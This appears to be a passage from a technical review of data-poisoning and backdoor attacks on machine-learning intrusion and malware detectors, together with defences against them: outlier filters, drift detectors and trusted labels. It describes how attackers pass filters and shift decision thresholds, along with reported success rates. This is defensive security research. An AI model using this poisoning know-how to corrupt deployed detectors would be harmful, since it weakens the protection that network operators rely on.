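On a dataset of botnet traffic from a university network, poisoning 0.1% of the training data let up to 70% of malicious examples containing the trigger get past a gradient boosting classifier, and poisoning 1% raised this to 95%. The attacker had a small labelled dataset similar to the victim's. On average, choosing features with a decision tree trained on this dataset worked at least as well as querying the victim's model, so the attacker did not need to query it.

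The choice of features mattered more. When an autoencoder produced the features from blocks of 100 connections, the attack's success rate was under 7% with 1% poison and only 63% with 10% poison. Severi and colleagues also warn that one of their methods, which generates new connections instead of copying recorded ones, could produce some that TCP does not allow.

The attack assumes that benign traffic keeps its label after the attacker adds connections to it. An expert might disagree, because in the basic version those connections come from recorded malicious traffic. The success rates are also for a backdoor, which lowered the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on clean traffic by less than 0.037 on average. The experiments show that an attacker can turn a plan for eight features into plausible traffic, but boundary samples may require control over many more features.

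### Filters for unusual records

An outlier filter removes records that lie unusually far from the rest of their class or in sparsely populated regions. Koh and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the filter can design poison to pass it. Severi and colleagues tested an isolation forest, a filter that their attacker had not specifically targeted. It splits data at random and treats records that become isolated after only a few splits as anomalies. They trained it on clean data and ran it on data with 1% poison. Its F1 score for finding the poison was between 0.012 and 0.019. If exactly 1% of the records it examined were poisoned, flagging every record would have scored about 0.020.

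Boundary samples may be easier to catch, because they lie outside the normal data by design. In the one-feature example, every honest normal record lies within 2 of the class mean, and a record at 4.8 is 2.8 away. If the defender accepts a new normal record only when it lies within 2 of the mean, the attacker can still send records at 4. If the defender also recalculates the mean after each round, the next records can go to 4.33, and so on. The table shows the thresholds after five rounds of 20 records, with no new honest traffic.

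| Rule for new normal records | Nearest-mean threshold | Maximum-margin threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.85 | 6.45 |
| Within 2 of the current mean | 5.65 | 5.80 |
| Within 2 of the original mean | 5.50 | 5.25 |

A filter that updates as the data shifts slows the attack but doesn't stop it. A filter fixed to the original data permanently limits the attack, keeping the maximum-margin threshold at 5.25 and preventing the nearest-mean threshold from ever passing 6. But the fixed filter rejects legitimate traffic that has moved to 4.5 because the company has adopted new software.

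*Data Contamination Defense Method for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) proposes a defence that focuses on the region where boundary samples lie. Its EdgeGAN algorithm trains a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce examples that another cannot tell from real ones. Fuzzing (trying many altered inputs) helps it learn the distribution of edge examples for the current model. The defence then uses mean squared error to look for new samples that fit the original model badly, and measures how well the updated model still classifies the old edge examples. To repair a poisoned model, it trains the model on malicious edge examples.

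The second check is well suited to detecting data drifting. If a known malicious edge example lies at 5.1, one round of records at 4.8 makes either toy learner classify it as normal, even though neither makes a mistake on the original data. On five intrusion detectors, the defence improved the detection of poison by 12.50% and the repair of poisoned models by 6.38% over earlier methods. These relative gains don't show how much poison still gets through. Natural drift can also change the correct label of an old edge example, and the check would then penalise a model for learning the new label.

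### Telling an attack from natural drift

Suppose 20 records arrive at 4.8, either from a harmless new program or from an attacker. The numbers are identical in both cases, so no detector that uses only the numbers can distinguish them. If the program is real, the threshold should rise from 5, because the program may sometimes produce harmless records slightly above that. If the records come from an attacker, the higher threshold lets a later intruder through at 5.2. Never changing the threshold would prevent this, but the detector would then fall behind natural drift.

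Sethi and Kantardzic describe their earlier drift detector, MD3, which monitors how many records fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain. Boundary samples would probably trigger it because they lie in that region, but a harmless new program probably would too. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that a detector for hostile environments must account for the attacker studying the deployed model first. Their framework does this, but for evasion, in which only the malicious traffic changes.

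Korycki and Krawczyk call natural changes in the data valid drift and an attacker's changes adversarial drift. In an instance-based attack, the attacker injects separate corrupted records, which can slow or exaggerate the model's response to valid drift. In a concept-based attack, the injected records form a coherent cluster that looks like a real new pattern. Such a cluster can fake a drift or cancel out a real one, and ordinary outlier filters are likely to miss it. Data drifting is closer to a concept-based attack, because its boundary samples all carry the same label and push the boundary in a consistent direction.

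To tell the two apart, Korycki and Krawczyk assume that valid drift becomes more and more visible, while attacks come in bursts and make up a small part of the data. Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the records it receives. For a record with features xᵢ and class indicators yₖ, the reconstruction error is

R = √[Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²],

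where x̃ᵢ and ỹₖ are the network's reconstructions. The detector averages R over small batches and fits a trend to the averages. It signals drift when the trend up to one batch no longer helps to predict the trend at the next. Two changes make it more robust. Its training limits the influence of extreme records, and a model of noise switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

They compared the robust detector with five established drift detectors on 12 data streams, including a version of the KDD intrusion data. Each detector triggered updates to the same kind of decision tree. For the instance-based attacks, they gave random wrong labels to 5% to 25% of the records. For the concept-based attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial clusters of 250 records each. The robust detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack, and did so again when only 5% to 30% of the records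 had labels. With the other five detectors, the concept-based attacks eventually pushed the classifier's accuracy below random guessing.

Even 100 clusters contain only 25,000 records, less than 1% of the 3.1 million in the KDD stream. Such a small share may do so much damage because, after a drift alarm, these systems replace the old classifier with one trained on a buffer of recent records. A cluster that arrives at the right time can fill much of that buffer.

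The ranking is more reliable than the robustness scores. Korycki and Krawczyk define the score as the relative loss of accuracy, (M₀ − M)/M₀, where M₀ is the accuracy on clean data and M the accuracy under attack. A lower score should be better, but their tables treat higher scores as better. On the KDD stream under concept-based attacks, for example, they give their detector 0.76 and the others 0.35 to 0.47. Their description of the accuracy curves agrees with the ranking, so the definition is probably reversed.

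It is less clear that the detector would recognise chronic poisoning. Random label flips have no consistent direction, and the artificial clusters were not placed to move a particular boundary. Chronic poisoning also violates the assumption about bursts, because each round extends the last and the change grows steadily, as valid drift would.

### Backdoors against a classifier and a drift detector

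Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked systems in which a drift detector and a human analyst support a malware classifier, a small neural network that labels programs malicious or benign. The drift detector selects the k programs that differ most from the training data, and the analyst examines them. In most of the experiments k is 500, about 8% of one month's files in the Bodmas dataset of Windows programs and 12% in the Androzoo dataset of Android apps. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious program benign and the drift detector does not select it.

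They tested two drift detectors. CADE uses an autoencoder trained to keep the classes apart, and measures a program's distance d from the average position of each class. Its score for a class is

|d − m|/(b · m),

where m is the median distance for that class's training programs and b is a constant. A program counts as drifted if its score is high for every class. Transcendent instead fits a linear SVM to the internal representation of the classifier or of an autoencoder. It calculates what share of a class's training programs fit the class no better than the new program does. A program counts as drifted if it fits its predicted class badly, another class well, or both. Distance from the SVM's boundary serves as the measure of fit, so boundary samples should usually look drifted to Transcendent.

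The attacker knows 10% of the benign programs and 10% of the malicious ones in the original training set. The attacker uses these to train a surrogate, either a classifier or an autoencoder, and to compute a trigger, which is one set of changes that makes malware in general look benign. The attacker adds the trigger to benign programs and uploads them to a public platform where the defender collects samples. The defender checks them roughly and correctly labels them as benign. Because the defender retrains on the most drifted samples, the poison needs a high drift score to get into the training set. At the time of attack, however, malware with the trigger needs to avoid a high score.

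The changes must leave the programs working, so the attacker may only increase feature values. In Bodmas, just 17 of the 2,381 features can change. In Androzoo, any of the 16,978 features can go from absent to present, though the experiments limit how many do. The table gives the percentage of malware with the trigger that the classifier alone called benign, before and after poisoning. The attacker added 1,000 poisoned programs to the defender's training set for Bodmas and 4,000 for Androzoo, about 3% and 5% of the enlarged sets. The Bodmas limits apply to features scaled from 0 to 1.

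| Data and limit on changes | Classifier as surrogate | Larger autoencoder as surrogate | Smaller autoencoder as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, 0.25 | 77.7 → 85.5 | 79.1 → 82.1 | 78.5 → 73.7 |
| Bodmas, 1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 95.6 → 91.3 |
| Androzoo, 50 features | 72.1 → 87.8 | 71.2 → 86.9 | 72.2 → 87.3 |
| Androzoo, 500 features | 98.9 → 100 | 94.9 → 99.6 | 95.4 → 99.7 |

The high success rates after poisoning are less alarming because the same trigger often fooled the clean classifier too. On Bodmas with the largest changes, poisoning added almost nothing to the success rate or reduced it. Poisoning helped most on Androzoo with 50 features, where success rose by 15 to 16 points. With as few as 100 poisoned programs, success rates on Bodmas were 87% to 100%, but the trigger had worked nearly as well or better without poisoning.

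Larger changes to malware generally helped it evade the classifier, but with the drift detector CADE added, they could make it less likely to evade both, because extreme feature values were unlike the training data. Transcendent with an autoencoder was more likely to accept such programs, since a program can be far from typical benign software and still lie far on the benign side of the decision boundary. On Bodmas, Transcendent was easier to evade when it used the classifier's internal representation instead of an autoencoder's.

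More poison could also reduce joint success against detectors that use an autoencoder. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to reconstruct many different poisoned programs and can't fit them all near the centre of the benign class, so it places programs with the trigger further away. Their measurements support this in some settings. With the smaller autoencoder as both surrogate and victim on Bodmas, raising the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 increased the distance of triggered malware from the benign centre from 1.15 to 2.33. With the larger autoencoder as the victim, the distance fell slightly, so a defender can't rely on extra poison to weaken the attack.

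These are backdoor attacks, and their success rates count only malware that carries the trigger. They don't measure general loss of accuracy, which data drifting aims to cause. The experiments also assume that every program added at retraining comes from the attacker. Still, the study gives reason not to rely on a drift detector to filter out poison. If the defender retrains on the samples that have drifted most, the detector may select boundary samples because they look unusual, leaving the analyst's label as the only check.

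### Safeguards that do not require a particular learner

Trusted labels counter the part of the attack that depends on self-labelling. If experts can label only a few records, the defender should choose some new records that the model classifies as normal but that lie near its boundary, and pick others at random so that an attacker cannot predict which ones an expert will examine. The defender could keep the remaining records out of the training set until they have trusted labels. Harmless traffic that resembles an attack would still enter the training set, because its label would be correct.

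A defender can use a fixed clean test set, which never takes in new traffic automatically, to compare models before deploying a new one. The comparison uses only the models' outputs, so it works for any type of learner. It should always include the original model as well as the latest one. With 500 malicious test records and a detection rate of 95%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a chronic attack that lowers the detection rate by one point per round could be mistaken for chance each time. After ten rounds, the total loss would be obvious in a comparison with the original model.

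The test set also needs records close to the boundary. In the one-feature example, the threshold can rise from 5 to almost 6.5 without causing a mistake on the original data, so a test set of similar records would not reveal this shift. Experts would have to add newly labelled records as traffic changes, and keep the old ones separate so that earlier results remain comparable. Even a good test set would miss most backdoors, because it does not contain the trigger.

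A cap on each source's share of new training data limits how much poison one sender can contribute. This protects a mean-based detector much better than a maximum-margin classifier, because a single accepted record can move the classifier's threshold. The cap also depends on knowing which records share a source. If each address may supply 1% of the data, an attacker with 20 compromised machines can supply 20%.
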